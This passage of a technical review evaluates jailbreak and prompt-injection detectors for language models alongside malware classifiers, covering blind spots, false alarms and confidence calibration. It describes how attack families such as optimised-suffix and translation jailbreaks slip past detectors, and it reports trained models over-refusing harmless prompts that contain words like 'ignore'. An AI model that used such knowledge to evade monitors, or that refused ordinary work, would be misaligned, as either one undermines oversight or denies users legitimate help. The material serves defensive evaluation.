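Even these averages hide large differences between attack families. The table shows MTK's AUC and detection rate after recalibration, still with a 5% budget. SAA attaches a template and an optimised string to a harmful request, Zulu translates the request, and AutoDAN uses automatically evolved templates. DrAttack splits the request into parts, and PAIR has another language model refine the request.

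| Family | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAA | 0.942 / 11.4% | 0.918 / 0.2% | 0.981 / 100% | 0.850 / 2.6% |
| Zulu | 0.902 / 3.4% | 0.975 / 75.2% | 0.958 / 68.8% | 0.866 / 10.8% |
| AutoDAN | 0.969 / 93.6% | 0.984 / 95.6% | 0.925 / 10.8% | 0.961 / 74.4% |
| DrAttack | 0.922 / 58.4% | 0.960 / 86.2% | 0.928 / 12.4% | 0.957 / 78.8% |
| PAIR | 0.936 / 76.8% | 0.956 / 82.8% | 0.977 / 90.6% | 0.939 / 72.6% |
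| Mean of all 12 | 0.935 / 57.0% | 0.962 / 74.2% | 0.943 / 60.8% | 0.912 / 55.4% |

MTK had its highest average detection rate on Llama-3, but it caught only one of the 500 SAA prompts there. The AUC for those prompts was 0.918, so a random harmless prompt scored higher than a random SAA prompt 8.2% of the time. If the SAA prompts all had similar scores, a threshold low enough to catch them would also flag about 8% of harmless prompts, which is more than the allowed false-positive rate.

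The result for SAA on Llama-2 comes close to the imaginary detector with an AUC of 0.94. When the false-positive rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%, detection rose from 11.4% to 100%. On a test with 500 harmless prompts, the higher false-positive rate means 11 more false alarms. A small change in the calibration sample could therefore determine whether this detector catches nearly all SAA prompts or very few. The miss on Llama-3 was less sensitive to such changes.

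The 500 SAA prompts in the original collection all make the same request, so the results might have depended on that request. Tehabsim and colleagues wrote 850 SAA prompts with different requests, and MTK's detection rates barely changed. When they removed the optimised characters from these prompts, detection rose from 11.2% to 93.5% on Llama-2 and from 0.7% to 96.9% on Llama-3. MTK could recognise the requests on these two models, but the optimised characters concealed them.

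MTK's reference examples depend partly on a random seed, and the table uses the seeds its developers had configured. By average AUC, the configured seed ranked second of 50 for Llama-2 and first for each of the other models, so the table shows MTK close to its best. The 100% detection of SAA on Mistral was especially lucky, since the rate ranged from 0% to 100% across the seeds, with a median of 30.3%. When the researchers kept the test prompts fixed and changed only the reference examples, the rate still ranged from 0% to 100%, while MTK's average AUC stayed fairly stable.

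### Ranking failures and threshold failures

A detector can miss a family because it ranks the attacks too low or because the threshold is too high for them. On Llama-3, the linear probe had an AUC of 0.586 for SAA, only a little better than guessing, and HiddenDetect's AUC was 0.090, which means that harmless prompts usually outscored the attacks. No sensible threshold would fix these ranking failures. MTK scored the same attacks above most harmless prompts but below the threshold. Lowering the threshold could fix that, if the operator can tolerate more false alarms. So could giving lower scores to the few harmless prompts that now outscore the attacks.

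Of the 16 combinations of an internal detector and a language model, 11 had at least one family of 50 or more prompts with an AUC of at least 0.85 but a detection rate below 20%. Nine still did when SAA was left out, and Zulu was such a family in eight of them.

At a stricter budget of 1%, the gap between AUC and detection widens:

| Detector and model | Mean AUC | Detection, 5% budget | Detection, 1% budget |
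|---|---|---|---|
| MTK on Llama-3 | 0.962 | 74.2% | 17.4% |
| Linear probe on Llama-3 | 0.938 | 68.3% | 41.6% |
| MTK on Llama-2 | 0.935 | 57.0% | 12.5% |
| Windowed perplexity on Llama-2 | 0.574 | 25.2% | 17.1% |

On Llama-3, MTK beats the linear probe on AUC and on detection at 5%, but at 1% the linear probe catches more than twice as many attacks. On Llama-2, the perplexity baseline also beats MTK at 1%, although its AUC is close to guessing. The baseline catches every SAA prompt, because these prompts contain very improbable strings of odd characters, but it does worse on jailbreaks in fluent language. It could therefore be a useful complement to another detector, despite its poor average score.

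These figures count prompts that try to break a model's rules, not harm that the detectors prevented. Tehabsim and colleagues examined 40 answers that an automatic judge had labelled harmful, and only 3 met a stricter standard of usable harm. The table is also not a fair ranking of the methods, because some of the detectors are adaptations. GradSafe's official version, for example, covers only Llama-2.

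### Are these misses underfitting?

MTK compares each new prompt with 1,600 stored prompts, half harmless and half malicious. It may miss SAA because it has no examples of that family, or because its method can't separate the family from harmless prompts even with examples. Tehabsim and colleagues tested this by changing the stored prompts.

At every layer of the language model it uses, MTK ranks the stored prompts by their similarity to the new prompt and averages the ranks of the nearest harmless ones. The average is 2 if the three nearest harmless prompts rank 1, 2 and 3, but rises to 3.67 if malicious prompts push them to 1, 3 and 7. An algorithm called an Isolation Forest then scores how unusual the sequence of averages is across the layers. On Llama-2, Llama-3 and Vicuna, SAA prompts had fewer malicious neighbours by this measure than harmless prompts did.

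The researchers replaced 200 of the stored malicious prompts with SAA prompts that were not in the test. As a control, they replaced the same 200 with other ordinary malicious prompts. They recalibrated the threshold each time and averaged the results over three sets of stored prompts.

| Model | Stored prompts | SAA caught | Other 11 families caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | Original | 4.0% | 61.0% |
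| | Control | 0.0% | 55.5% |
| | With SAA | 70.6% | 56.4% |
| Llama-3 | Original | 0.2% | 78.5% |
| | Control | 0.2% | 78.9% |
| | With SAA | 100% | 72.7% |
| Vicuna | Original | 1.1% | 56.3% |
| | Control | 0.9% | 55.9% |
| | With SAA | 100% | 49.2% |
| Mistral | Original | 43.8% | 47.2% |
| | Control | 35.7% | 41.7% |
| | With SAA | 32.4% | 9.5% |

On Llama-3 and Vicuna, MTK missed SAA prompts because the original examples contained none. Adding SAA examples fixed the problem, but adding other new examples did not. This fits hidden underfitting, though errors on the original examples could not have revealed it.

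The repair also lowered detection of the other families by 6 to 7 points on both models. The SAA prompts may have interfered with the comparisons, or MTK may have needed the 200 ordinary prompts that the SAA prompts replaced. The control can't distinguish between these explanations, because it kept the number of ordinary malicious prompts the same.

On Mistral, adding examples of the missed family made the detector slightly worse at detecting that family and almost unable to detect the others. More data of this kind would not fix the detector. Its method may be unable to handle all twelve families at once on Mistral, although the table covers only one family and one way of adding examples.

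### Malware that antivirus products missed

Testers can also look for misses that an average score hides by collecting attacks that got past other defences. For EMBER2024, Joyce and colleagues collected the 6,315 malicious files that every antivirus product had at first missed. Testing with these files lowered the detector's AUC from 0.9969 to 0.9542. Age alone can't explain the drop, because the files come from all 64 weeks of the collection, including the 52 used for training.

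The loss varied greatly between file types. The last column shows separate detectors that Joyce and colleagues trained, with the same settings, on files of one type only:

| File type | Share of training files | AUC, ordinary test | AUC, challenge set | AUC, challenge set, separate detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Windows | 59% | 0.998 | 0.966 | 0.969 |
| 64-bit Windows | 20% | 0.998 | 0.942 | 0.950 |
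| .NET (Windows) | 10% | 0.997 | 0.977 | 0.987 |
| Android | 8% | 0.973 | 0.870 | 0.910 |
| PDF | 2% | 0.988 | 0.780 | 0.907 |
| Linux | 1% | 0.989 | 0.898 | 0.931 |

On the ordinary test, a random harmless PDF outscored a random malicious one 1.2% of the time. With malicious PDFs from the challenge set, this rose to 22%. The PDF-only detector roughly halved that figure without any additional training files. This looks like hidden underfitting, since the general detector had apparently learned less about PDFs than its training data allowed. A likely reason is that its 500 trees were shared across all six file types, and nearly nine in ten training files were Windows programs. Using a separate detector for each file type helped least with Windows programs.

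For Android apps, the separate detector had a higher AUC than the other detector (0.910 versus 0.870) but a much smaller area under the precision-recall curve (0.237 versus 0.764). Both were tested on the same files, so the share of malware can't explain the smaller area. The separate detector must have ranked the apps better overall while placing more of the harmless apps at the very top, where a strict threshold would lie.

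Joyce and colleagues do not report a detection rate at a 1% false positive rate for the challenge set, and an AUC of 0.9542 does not guarantee any particular detection rate there. That detection rate would matter to a company that already runs several antivirus products, because another detector is useful to it mainly for catching files those products miss.

### Harmless prompts with suspicious words

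A good average can also conceal harmless inputs that a detector keeps flagging. Attackers often tell a language model to ignore its instructions, so a detector may learn to treat the word "ignore" as a sign of attack. *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) gives the example of a programmer who asks whether to ignore a warning in some code.

To measure the problem, Li and Liu built NotInject, a set of 339 harmless prompts. They looked for words typical of attacks by comparing how often words occurred in attacks and in ordinary prompts. A language model and three people with security expertise then narrowed the list to 113 words. Li and Liu had the language model write harmless sentences containing one, two or three of these words, and checked them by hand.

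| Detector | NotInject prompts flagged | Other harmless prompts flagged | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 99.1% | 73.2% | 97.1% |
| ProtectAIv2 | 43.4% | 13.8% | 48.6% |
| LakeraGuard | 12.4% | 9.1% | 53.2% |
| LlamaGuard3 | 0.3% | 4.8% | 28.3% |

LlamaGuard3 almost never flagged a NotInject prompt, but it also missed most attacks. It was built to detect harmful content in general, not prompt injection. PromptGuard caught nearly every attack by flagging nearly everything. A NotInject score therefore means little without the detection rate.

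NotInject prompts may be unusual in other ways, so these results don't prove that the words themselves cause the false alarms. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*. They made two copies of a harmless prompt, inserting a typical attack word such as "override" into one and an unrelated technical term of similar length into the other. The attack word raised wrongful refusals by up to 50%, while the technical term had no such effect. Some of the systems were language models trained to resist attacks rather than separate detectors, but these models had learned from similarly labelled examples.

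Such training can also make a system refuse harmless texts because of their topic. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) tested models on 61 harmless texts with words like "ignore" and "bypass". Models trained with the StruQ method wrongly refused 70% to 71% of them whatever the subject. Models trained with SecAlign wrongly refused 3.3% to 6.7% of the general texts but 45% to 65% of those about security. An average over ordinary users would hide most of that problem, which security staff would face every day.

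### When the harmless prompts resemble attacks

In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, Akinrele and Gowda (2026) measured how well detectors still catch attacks when the harmless prompts are hard to classify. They trained detectors on 694 prompts and tested them on similar prompts and on three other collections, one of which combined prompt injections with NotInject. They chose each threshold on validation data and kept it fixed. A different detector had the best average F1 in each of the four tests.

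One comparison shows how a harmful change can look like an improvement. The simplest detector weighs how often words and pairs of words occur. Akinrele and Gowda added features that mark typical attack phrases, such as instructions to disregard rules:

| Detector | AUC, similar prompts | AUC, with NotInject | Detection at 5% false positives, with NotInject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 0.896 | 0.923 | 54.5% |
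| Word counts and attack phrases | 0.920 | 0.778 | 4.7% |

The new features raised the AUC on similar prompts, but with NotInject they made the detector nearly useless at a strict threshold, because many harmless prompts now scored as high as the attacks.

LLM Guard, a ready-made tool that uses ProtectAIv2, caught 33.3% of attacks at 5% false positives in a more ordinary collection of injections. In the test with NotInject it caught 0.3%, and at 1% false positives it caught none. (With 339 harmless prompts, 1% is only about three, and these rates again assume a new threshold for each collection.)

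### Does training on suspicious words solve the problem?

Li and Liu tried to remove the word bias from their own detector, InjecGuard. They fed it each token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary separately and noted which ones it flagged. A language model then wrote 1,000 harmless prompts containing those tokens, and they added these to the training data and retrained the detector from scratch. The share of NotInject prompts it flagged fell from 35.7% to 12.7%, and the share of attacks it caught rose from 76.0% to 77.4%. However, the same language model wrote both these added prompts and NotInject, so the test may exaggerate the benefit for real users.

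Newer detectors do much better on NotInject. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that several flag at most 4% of the prompts, even among those with three suspicious words. Another detector, Granite, flags 1.8% of prompts with one suspicious word and 10.6% of prompts with three.

Low false-alarm rates on NotInject may not carry over to prompts that people really write. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) tested detectors on harmless prompts about security from public collections and on harmless prompts written for the test. One detector with an F1 above 0.98 on its ordinary test flagged about a third of the public prompts. Adding harmless prompts with suspicious wording to the training data almost eliminated false alarms on the prompts written for the test, but most of those on the public prompts remained. Adding more such training prompts did not close the gap. Shire and Kim did not try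 training prompts that matched the public collections, which might have worked better.

Shire and Kim also tried every threshold for three types of detector, looking for one with an F1 of at least 0.95 and a false-positive rate of at most 10% on the public prompts. They found none, and the lowest false-positive rates were between 23% and 28%, so adjusting the threshold alone could not fix these detectors. Shire and Kim chose the prompts to provoke false alarms, so these rates are not estimates for ordinary traffic.

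A detector can flag a particular group of harmless inputs for reasons other than suspicious words. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) describes further training of the detector Prompt Guard 2 on text from several sources, some of it containing hidden attacks. After the first pass through the training data, the detector flagged none of the harmless Wikipedia text, but after the third it flagged 47%. It had apparently begun to treat text from Wikipedia as a sign of attack. The false-positive rate for every other source stayed at 3% or less. F1 over all sources rose from 0.934 to 0.941, so a developer who chose the version with the best F1 would have chosen the one that flags Wikipedia.

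Shire and Kim found similar differences between fields of work. A detector based on the small language model DistilBERT caught only 43.5% of the attacks in prompts about code, but nearly all of them in other fields. A detector based on word frequencies caught its usual share of attacks in legal prompts, but also flagged 25.2% of the harmless ones. It would block about a quarter of the legitimate questions from a law firm whose prompts resembled those in the test.

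## Does a detector's confidence show when it is wrong?

The error rates given so far all come from inputs whose labels the testers knew. Once a detector is deployed, labels arrive late or never. Analysts may discover a missed attack months later, and they can check only a small share of inputs. *Transcending Transcend* (Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2020) cites an estimate that an average company can label 80 samples a day. Operators therefore rely on the detector's confidence to decide which verdicts to trust.

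Security teams use a detector's confidence in two ways. In selective classification, the system withholds its verdict on uncertain inputs and sends them to an analyst. In active learning, analysts label the uncertain inputs and developers retrain the detector on them. Both work well only if the uncertain inputs include most of the errors.

### Calibration and ranking

A detector is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 90% of the verdicts it gives with 90% confidence are correct. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups verdicts into bins by confidence and finds the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of correct verdicts. It then averages these gaps, weighting each gap by the number of verdicts in its bin.

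A confidence ranking is the order of the verdicts from most to least certain. It is good if the errors come last.

A detector's confidence can be well calibrated without separating errors from correct verdicts, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose a detector is right about 90 of 100 files. If it reports 90% confidence for every file, its calibration is perfect, but the confidence values don't help anyone find the ten errors. If it reports 99% for the 90 correct verdicts and 98% for the ten wrong ones, its calibration is poor, but an analyst who checks the ten least certain files will find every error. Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025), in *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, stress that the usual repair for poor calibration rescales the confidence values without changing their order. It therefore cannot improve the choice of which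 verdicts to withhold.

### Conformal rejection

A detector's stated probability can be high even for an input unlike anything in its training data. Some systems therefore measure separately how unfamiliar an input is. *Transcend* (Jordaney, Sharad and colleagues, 2017) does this using a method from conformal prediction, a branch of statistics that compares each new case with past ones. Barbero and colleagues developed this method into a system called Transcendent, and the Transcendent dataset comes from their test.

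The method needs a measure of strangeness. Drebin separates malware from harmless apps with a flat boundary, so Barbero and colleagues treat an app as stranger the closer it is to that boundary. Suppose Drebin classifies a new app as malware. The system compares it with 99 known malicious apps, called calibration samples, and finds that three are at least as strange. Counting the new app, four of 100 apps are at least that strange, so the p-value is 0.04. (Barbero and colleagues leave the new app out of the count, which gives 3/99, or about 0.03.) If the threshold for malware verdicts is 0.05, the system withholds this verdict. Harmless verdicts have their own calibration samples and threshold.

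If the new app comes from the same distribution as the 99 samples, it is equally likely to take any place when all 100 are ranked by strangeness. Because the p-value counts the new app, a value of 0.04 or less should then occur at most 4% of the time. If 20% of this month's apps have p-values that low, the apps have probably changed.

The original method retrained the detector once for every training example, which would have taken an estimated 1.9 years of processor time in Barbero and colleagues' experiment. They proposed faster versions. One sets aside part of the training data for calibration. Another divides the data into ten parts, uses each in turn for calibration, and accepts a verdict if most of the ten resulting evaluators accept it.

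They trained Drebin on apps from 2014 and tested it on the next 48 months. They chose the thresholds that gave the highest F1 on accepted apps while withholding less than 15% of the calibration data. For comparison, they also withheld verdicts on the basis of the detector's own probabilities. The table shows the area under time (AUT) for F1:

| Basis for withholding | All apps | Accepted apps | Withheld apps |
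|---|---|---|---|
| p-values, one calibration part | 0.440 | 0.762 | 0.000 |
| p-values, ten calibration parts | 0.483 | 0.950 | 0.064 |
| Own probabilities, one part | 0.405 | 0.388 | 0.426 |
| Own probabilities, ten parts | 0.455 | 0.532 | 0.410 |

The p-values separated good verdicts from bad ones far better than the probabilities did. With one calibration part, withholding verdicts based on their probabilities lowered F1 on the accepted apps.

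The F1 score of 0.000 means that none of the withheld verdicts was a correct detection. Some could still have been correct "harmless" verdicts, because F1 does not count harmless apps that a detector correctly passes. Barbero and colleagues, however, take the score to mean that every withheld verdict was wrong.

The high scores on accepted apps also depend on how many apps the system withheld. It withheld an average of 26 a day, while the whole collection contains only about 14 malicious apps per day, so a system could reach an F1 near 1 by sending most of the difficult malware to analysts. A company that can label 80 apps a day could handle that workload.

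Jordaney and colleagues' original Android test was easier. It simulated change over time by joining two separate collections, and by one measure the training and testing malware differed almost four times as much as in Barbero and colleagues' data. Some of the difference it detected may therefore have come from the change of source rather than the passage of time.

### Distance from known classes

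*CADE*, by Yang, Guo and colleagues, looks for inputs that belong to no known class, such as malware from a new family. A neural network compresses each input into a short list of numbers, which are treated as the coordinates of a point. Contrastive learning groups these points by class. The network also learns to reconstruct each input from its list, so that the list keeps the input's details.

For each class, CADE finds the centre of the training points, the median distance m from that centre, and the median absolute deviation (MAD), which measures how much the distances typically vary around m. A new input at distance d from the centre gets the score |d − m|/MAD for that class, and its final score is the lowest over all classes. Suppose an input is 4 units from the centre of class A, where m is 2 and MAD is 0.5, and 9 units from the centre of class B, where m is 3 and MAD is 1. It scores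 4 for A and 6 for B, so its final score is 4, meaning that even for the class it matches best, its distance from the centre is four MADs from the median.

The two methods can disagree about the same input. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) studied attacks on both kinds of monitor in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* and found that an input far from every class centre can also be far from the decision boundary. For example, if the boundary is at 0 on a line and the known malware is around 2, a new file at 10 is very strange by CADE's measure. But it is the least strange malware of all by the measure that Barbero and colleagues used for Drebin, because no known example is further from the boundary.

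Neither method directly measures whether a verdict is wrong. A detector can correctly classify a harmless app that looks unusual, and it can miss malware that closely resembles ordinary apps.

### Scoring a confidence ranking

Testers who have the true labels can use a risk-coverage curve to check whether strange or uncertain inputs get more wrong verdicts. Coverage is the share of verdicts the system accepts, starting with the most certain, and risk is the share of accepted verdicts that are wrong. A good ranking keeps risk low until the system accepts nearly all verdicts.

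The area under this curve is the average risk over all levels of coverage. With n verdicts, where e(k) is 1 if the k-th most certain verdict is wrong and 0 if it is right,

area = (1/n) × the sum over j from 1 to n of (e(1) + … + e(j))/j

The table works this out for five verdicts, one of which is wrong:

| Verdicts accepted | Risk if the error is ranked last | Risk if it is third | Risk if it is first |
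|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 4 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| Area (average risk) | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.46 |
| Excess over the ideal order | 0 | 0.12 | 0.42 |

Even the ideal order has an area of 0.04, because the detector still makes one error. Subtracting 0.04 from the detector's actual area gives the excess area, which measures how much the detector's ranking adds to the risk. An error ranked first increases the area most, because it stays among the accepted verdicts however strict the system is.

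A random order would have an average area of 0.20, which equals the detector's error rate, and an excess of 0.16. The excess therefore depends on both how many errors a detector makes and how it ranks them, and Herzog and colleagues advise reading it together with F1.

### Sixteen confidence scores over 30 months

Herzog and colleagues built these measures into an evaluation framework called AURORA. In the October 2026 version of their study, they tested ten Android malware detectors on the Hypercube dataset, extended to 224,965 apps. They trained each detector on 67,953 apps from 2021. Every month after that, they added labels for 400 apps that a confidence score ranked least certain and updated the detector. They set the first threshold on data from January to June 2022 and reported results for the next 30 months, averaged over five runs.

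Two detectors had two alternative confidence scores each, which brings the count to twelve. Conformal versions of Drebin and DeepDrebin provided four more, and the table shows ten of these sixteen scores. DRMD is a detector trained by reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm learns from rewards and penalties. HCC's pseudo-loss compares an app with its nearest labelled neighbours and rises when those neighbours don't fit the verdict.

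| Detector and confidence score | F1, all apps | Excess area (× 100) | Share of errors among the 400 least certain apps | F1, accepted apps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRMD, own output | 43.5% | 5.41 | 30.6% | 43.6% |
| RAMDA, own output | 41.5% | 6.15 | 30.1% | 34.2% |
| HCC, own output | 39.1% | 5.36 | 27.4% | 25.8% |
| HCC, pseudo-loss | 39.1% | 7.12 | 17.2% | 43.2% |
| DeepDrebin, own output | 38.5% | 4.53 | 30.3% | 31.1% |
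| DeepDrebin, conformal | 38.4% | 4.70 | 26.7% | 45.4% |
| CADE, own output | 38.3% | 7.04 | 21.4% | 2.7% |
| CADE, distance | 38.3% | 8.20 | 18.0% | 42.5% |
| Drebin, own output | 30.4% | 5.18 | 29.7% | 23.1% |
| Drebin, conformal | 32.2% | 5.17 | 27.2% | 38.2% |

DRMD had the highest F1, but DeepDrebin's confidence best revealed its errors, as measured by excess area. This was also true when the researchers labelled 50, 100 or 200 apps a month.

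With any of the scores, analysts who reviewed the 400 least certain apps would have caught at most 30.6% of a month's errors. Every score was still useful, because reviewing 400 apps chosen at random would have caught 11.7% on average.

Some of the remaining errors were among the most certain verdicts. About 8% of all verdicts were wrong, but the error rate was 16.8% among the 1% that CADE's distance score ranked as safest. Accepting apps in this order gave a higher error rate than accepting them at random until about 35% had been accepted. The errors were concentrated at distances typical of the training data, so CADE treated these apps as familiar. DRMD was wrong on 13.0% of its most certain 1% of verdicts and 5.5% of its most certain 10%. DeepDrebin did better, with 4.6% wrong in the more certain half of its verdicts.

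### Why withholding uncertain cases can lower F1

For the last column of the table, Herzog and colleagues simulated the system in use. At the start of each month, they set a threshold that would have withheld an average of 400 apps a month over the previous six months. Setting this threshold requires no labels. They then calculated F1 on the apps that the system accepted.

For nine of the sixteen scores, F1 on the accepted apps was lower than on all apps. (CADE's own output is an extreme case. Many apps had tied scores, and the system withheld 23.6% of them, about twice the target.)

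A made-up example shows how this can happen with a reasonable ranking. Of 1,000 apps, 100 are malicious. The detector catches 40 of them, misses 60 and also flags 20 harmless apps, so its F1 is 0.50. The system then withholds the 50 least certain apps:

| | All 1,000 apps | 50 withheld | 950 accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware caught | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Malware missed | 60 | 15 | 45 |
| Harmless apps flagged | 20 | 5 | 15 |
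| Harmless apps passed | 880 | 10 | 870 |
| Share of verdicts wrong | 8.0% | 40.0% | 6.3% |
| F1 | 0.50 | | 0.40 |

The withheld apps contain five times the usual share of errors, and the error rate on the remaining apps falls. But F1 also falls, because the detector had low confidence in half of its correct detections and the system withheld them.

A company that sends withheld apps to analysts can still catch the malicious ones. If the analysts label all 50 correctly, the combined system catches 55 malicious apps with 15 false alarms, and its F1 is 0.65. Herzog and colleagues therefore say that F1 on accepted apps does not estimate how the detector and its analysts perform together. F1 on accepted apps still matters to a company that acts on the accepted verdicts immediately and lets the others wait.

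The conformal scores raised F1 on accepted apps by 6.0 to 7.0 points, the largest gains in the study. Better ranking of errors does not explain these gains, because the scores' excess area was about the same as that of the detectors' own outputs, or slightly worse for DeepDrebin. The gains probably arise because the conformal scores compare a malware verdict only with known malware. A detector may give most malware lower confidence than most harmless apps. A single ranking would then put many correct detections near the bottom, even though their confidence is normal for malware.

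### Was the decline specific to one dataset?

Every detector's F1 fell over the 30 months, at every labelling budget. Herzog and colleagues measured the trend with the Theil–Sen slope, the median slope over all pairs of months. With 400 labels a month, the detectors lost between 0.81 and 1.61 points a month. Even the slowest decline adds up to more than 20 points over the whole period.

The rankings usually got worse too. For DRMD, the probability that a wrong verdict was less certain than a correct one fell from 0.74 in the first six months to 0.62 in the last six, where 0.5 means guessing. For HCC's pseudo-loss, it fell from 0.62 to 0.48. This probability trended downward for thirteen of the sixteen scores. It also fell for the conformal scores, and faster than for the detectors they were based on.

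Results were much better when Herzog and colleagues ran four of the detectors and the conformal versions on three older datasets. F1 was nearly flat over time on APIGraph, fell by at most 0.55 points a month on Transcendent, and mostly rose on a collection from AndroZoo. On APIGraph, with 400 labels a month, the 400 apps DeepDrebin was least certain about included 70.6% of its errors, compared with 11.8% for a random choice. Withholding raised F1 for DeepDrebin and all four conformal scores on all three datasets.

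Rankings are therefore not as poor on every collection as they are on Hypercube. Hypercube may be harder because it includes malware that as few as two antivirus products flag, but the older experiments also covered different periods and updated the detectors differently. Rankings can also get worse when F1 does not. On the AndroZoo collection with 50 labels a month, DeepDrebin's F1 rose by 1.81 points a month, while the probability that an error was less certain than a correct verdict fell from 0.76 to 0.46.

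The evidence about DRMD also conflicts. In AURORA, withholding verdicts changed its F1 by only 0.1 points. McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *DRMD*, designed the detector to learn when to withhold a verdict. In training, it is penalized heavily for withholding a verdict that would have been right and rewarded slightly for withholding a wrong one. Herzog and colleagues switched this option off. But McFadden and colleagues also tested a version without it, on an earlier release of Hypercube and without retraining, and its AUT rose from 60.8% to 74.9% when they withheld verdicts on 400 apps a month. The benefit of withholding seems to depend on the data, the updates and the choice of threshold as much as on the detector.

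### Prompt-injection detectors that miss with near-certainty

Detectors of malicious prompts usually give a score between 0 and 1 that operators can read as the probability of an attack. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) measured how low missed attacks score. He tested ProtectAI-v2 and two sizes of Prompt Guard 2, with thresholds that flagged 1% of harmless prompts in an ordinary collection. He then kept those thresholds and changed the attacks. Two of the new sets hid instructions in emails and tables. In one, the instructions told the model to insert scams or misinformation, and in the other they hijacked the task, for example by making the model answer in code or emoji.

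| Detector | Threshold | Ordinary injections missed | Hidden scams and misinformation missed | Hidden hijacks missed | Jailbreaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI-v2 | 0.028 | 54.8% | 65.0% | 69.3% | 13.6% |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger | 0.004 | 53.2% | 21.7% | 69.3% | 1.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2, smaller | 0.021 | 83.7% | 90.0% | 96.7% | 8.3% |

Biswas defines severity as the average of 1 minus the score over the missed attacks. Severity was at least 0.99 wherever there were enough misses to calculate it. An operator who read the scores as probabilities would have believed that these attacks were almost certainly harmless. But against two small language models, hidden instructions that the detectors missed succeeded roughly 40% of the time, about as often as those they caught.

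The severity figures are less striking than they look because the thresholds are so low. Any attack that the larger Prompt Guard 2 misses scores below 0.004, so its severity must exceed 0.996. Biswas acknowledges this and reports that the missed attacks scored about 0.001 to 0.007 on average, well below the thresholds in most cases.

Such misses can go unnoticed in an ordinary calibration test. For hidden scams and misinformation, the larger Prompt Guard 2 had a calibration error of 0.062 over attacks and harmless documents together. The test contained 60 attacks and 778 harmless documents, so a program that scored everything as 0 would have had an error of 0.07. Biswas also calculated the error on the attacks alone, which was 0.907. This figure measures how low the attacks scored. Even a perfectly calibrated detector would have an error above 0 on the attacks alone if some of them were indistinguishable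 from harmless text.

Biswas argues that sending uncertain prompts to a person would not catch these attacks, because the attacks' scores do not look uncertain. He did not test this with a risk-coverage curve, and the argument is stronger for some detectors than for others. On hidden hijacks, the three detectors had AUCs of 0.42 to 0.63, so reviewing the highest-scoring prompts that they passed would help little. He also instructed a language model to judge whether a text contained an injection. It missed 80.5% of the hijacks at its fixed threshold, with a severity of 1.000, but its AUC was 0.91. Its scores were badly calibrated but ranked most hijacks above most harmless documents, so a reviewer who started with the highest-scoring prompts that it passed would find many of the attacks.

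### What can operators detect without labels?

Without labels, operators can still detect that something has changed by tracking the inputs, the scores, the share of inputs flagged and the share on which the detector withholds a verdict. In Barbero and colleagues' Android test, the share of withheld apps rose each year as Drebin deteriorated. In a similar test on Windows files, a surge of unfamiliar malware in the sixth month led the system to withhold more verdicts. A rise in withheld verdicts gives engineers a reason to investigate before anyone has confirmed an error.

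The size of a change in attacks is a poor predictor of how much it harms a detector. Biswas trained a classifier to distinguish his original attacks from each new set, and it did so almost perfectly every time (AUC 0.99 to 1.00). The jailbreaks were as easy to distinguish as the hidden hijacks, although the detectors caught most of the jailbreaks and missed most of the hijacks. An alarm based on this measure would have responded equally to both.

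Nor does a quiet monitor show that a detector still works. In AURORA, thirteen of the sixteen scores withheld less than their target share of apps on average, and for twelve of these the shortfall grew while F1 was falling. Resetting the threshold every month from recent scores may have hidden some of the change. But a fixed threshold was no more dependable. With a target of 400 apps a month, it withheld an average of 104 for DeepDrebin and 1,159 for HCC's pseudo-loss, and both detectors were losing a little over one point of F1 a month. (Fewer apps arrived in later months, which accounts for part of DeepDrebin's low figure.)

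Concept shift in the strict sense, where the inputs stay the same but their correct labels change, cannot be detected from a detector's confidence. Suppose 100 files with identical features arrive every month. Last year 95 of them were malicious, and this year only five are. Because the inputs haven't changed, the detector's scores, confidence and p-values haven't either. Without labels, there is no way to tell that most of its verdicts on these files are now wrong.

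Some systems use the detector's own verdicts in place of the missing labels. Barbero and colleagues tested one of them, DroidEvolver, which updates itself with labels it predicted. Its performance held steady for most of a two-year test, then dropped in the last four months. They attribute the drop to wrong labels feeding back into the system.

Herzog and colleagues point out that a sample of only the least certain inputs does not represent the accepted verdicts, so it cannot show how many of those are wrong. Labelling a random sample of accepted inputs gives an estimate of that number, including errors made with high confidence. This takes a fair number of labels if errors are rare. If 1% of accepted files are missed attacks, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of containing at least one.

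## What can be learned about a detector whose workings cannot be read?

Labels on a random sample of verdicts show how often a detector is wrong, but not why. Without the reason, an operator can't predict which future inputs will cause errors. When nobody can read a detector's workings, investigators have to infer its reasons from outside, and how much they can infer depends on their access:

| Access | Typical investigator | Tests this allows |
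|---|---|---|
| Verdicts only | A customer of an antivirus product | Change an input and see whether the verdict changes |
| Scores | A customer of a service that returns probabilities | Measure changes too small to alter a verdict |
| Training data as well | A buyer whose supplier shares the data | Imitate the detector with a readable model, or remove a feature and retrain |
| Internal signals | The developer, or anyone with an open detector | Trace a score back through the calculation |

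### Changing one property at a time

Anyone who can submit inputs to a detector can run a paired-input test, which changes one property of an input and compares the two verdicts. If the verdict changes when the tester reformats source code, pads a file or changes its stored creation date, the detector probably relies on a shortcut, which suggests overfitting. If the verdict stays the same when the tester removes the attack itself, the detector may never have learned what makes the input an attack, which suggests underfitting. Li, Yu and colleagues ran such a test by inserting "override" into harmless prompts.

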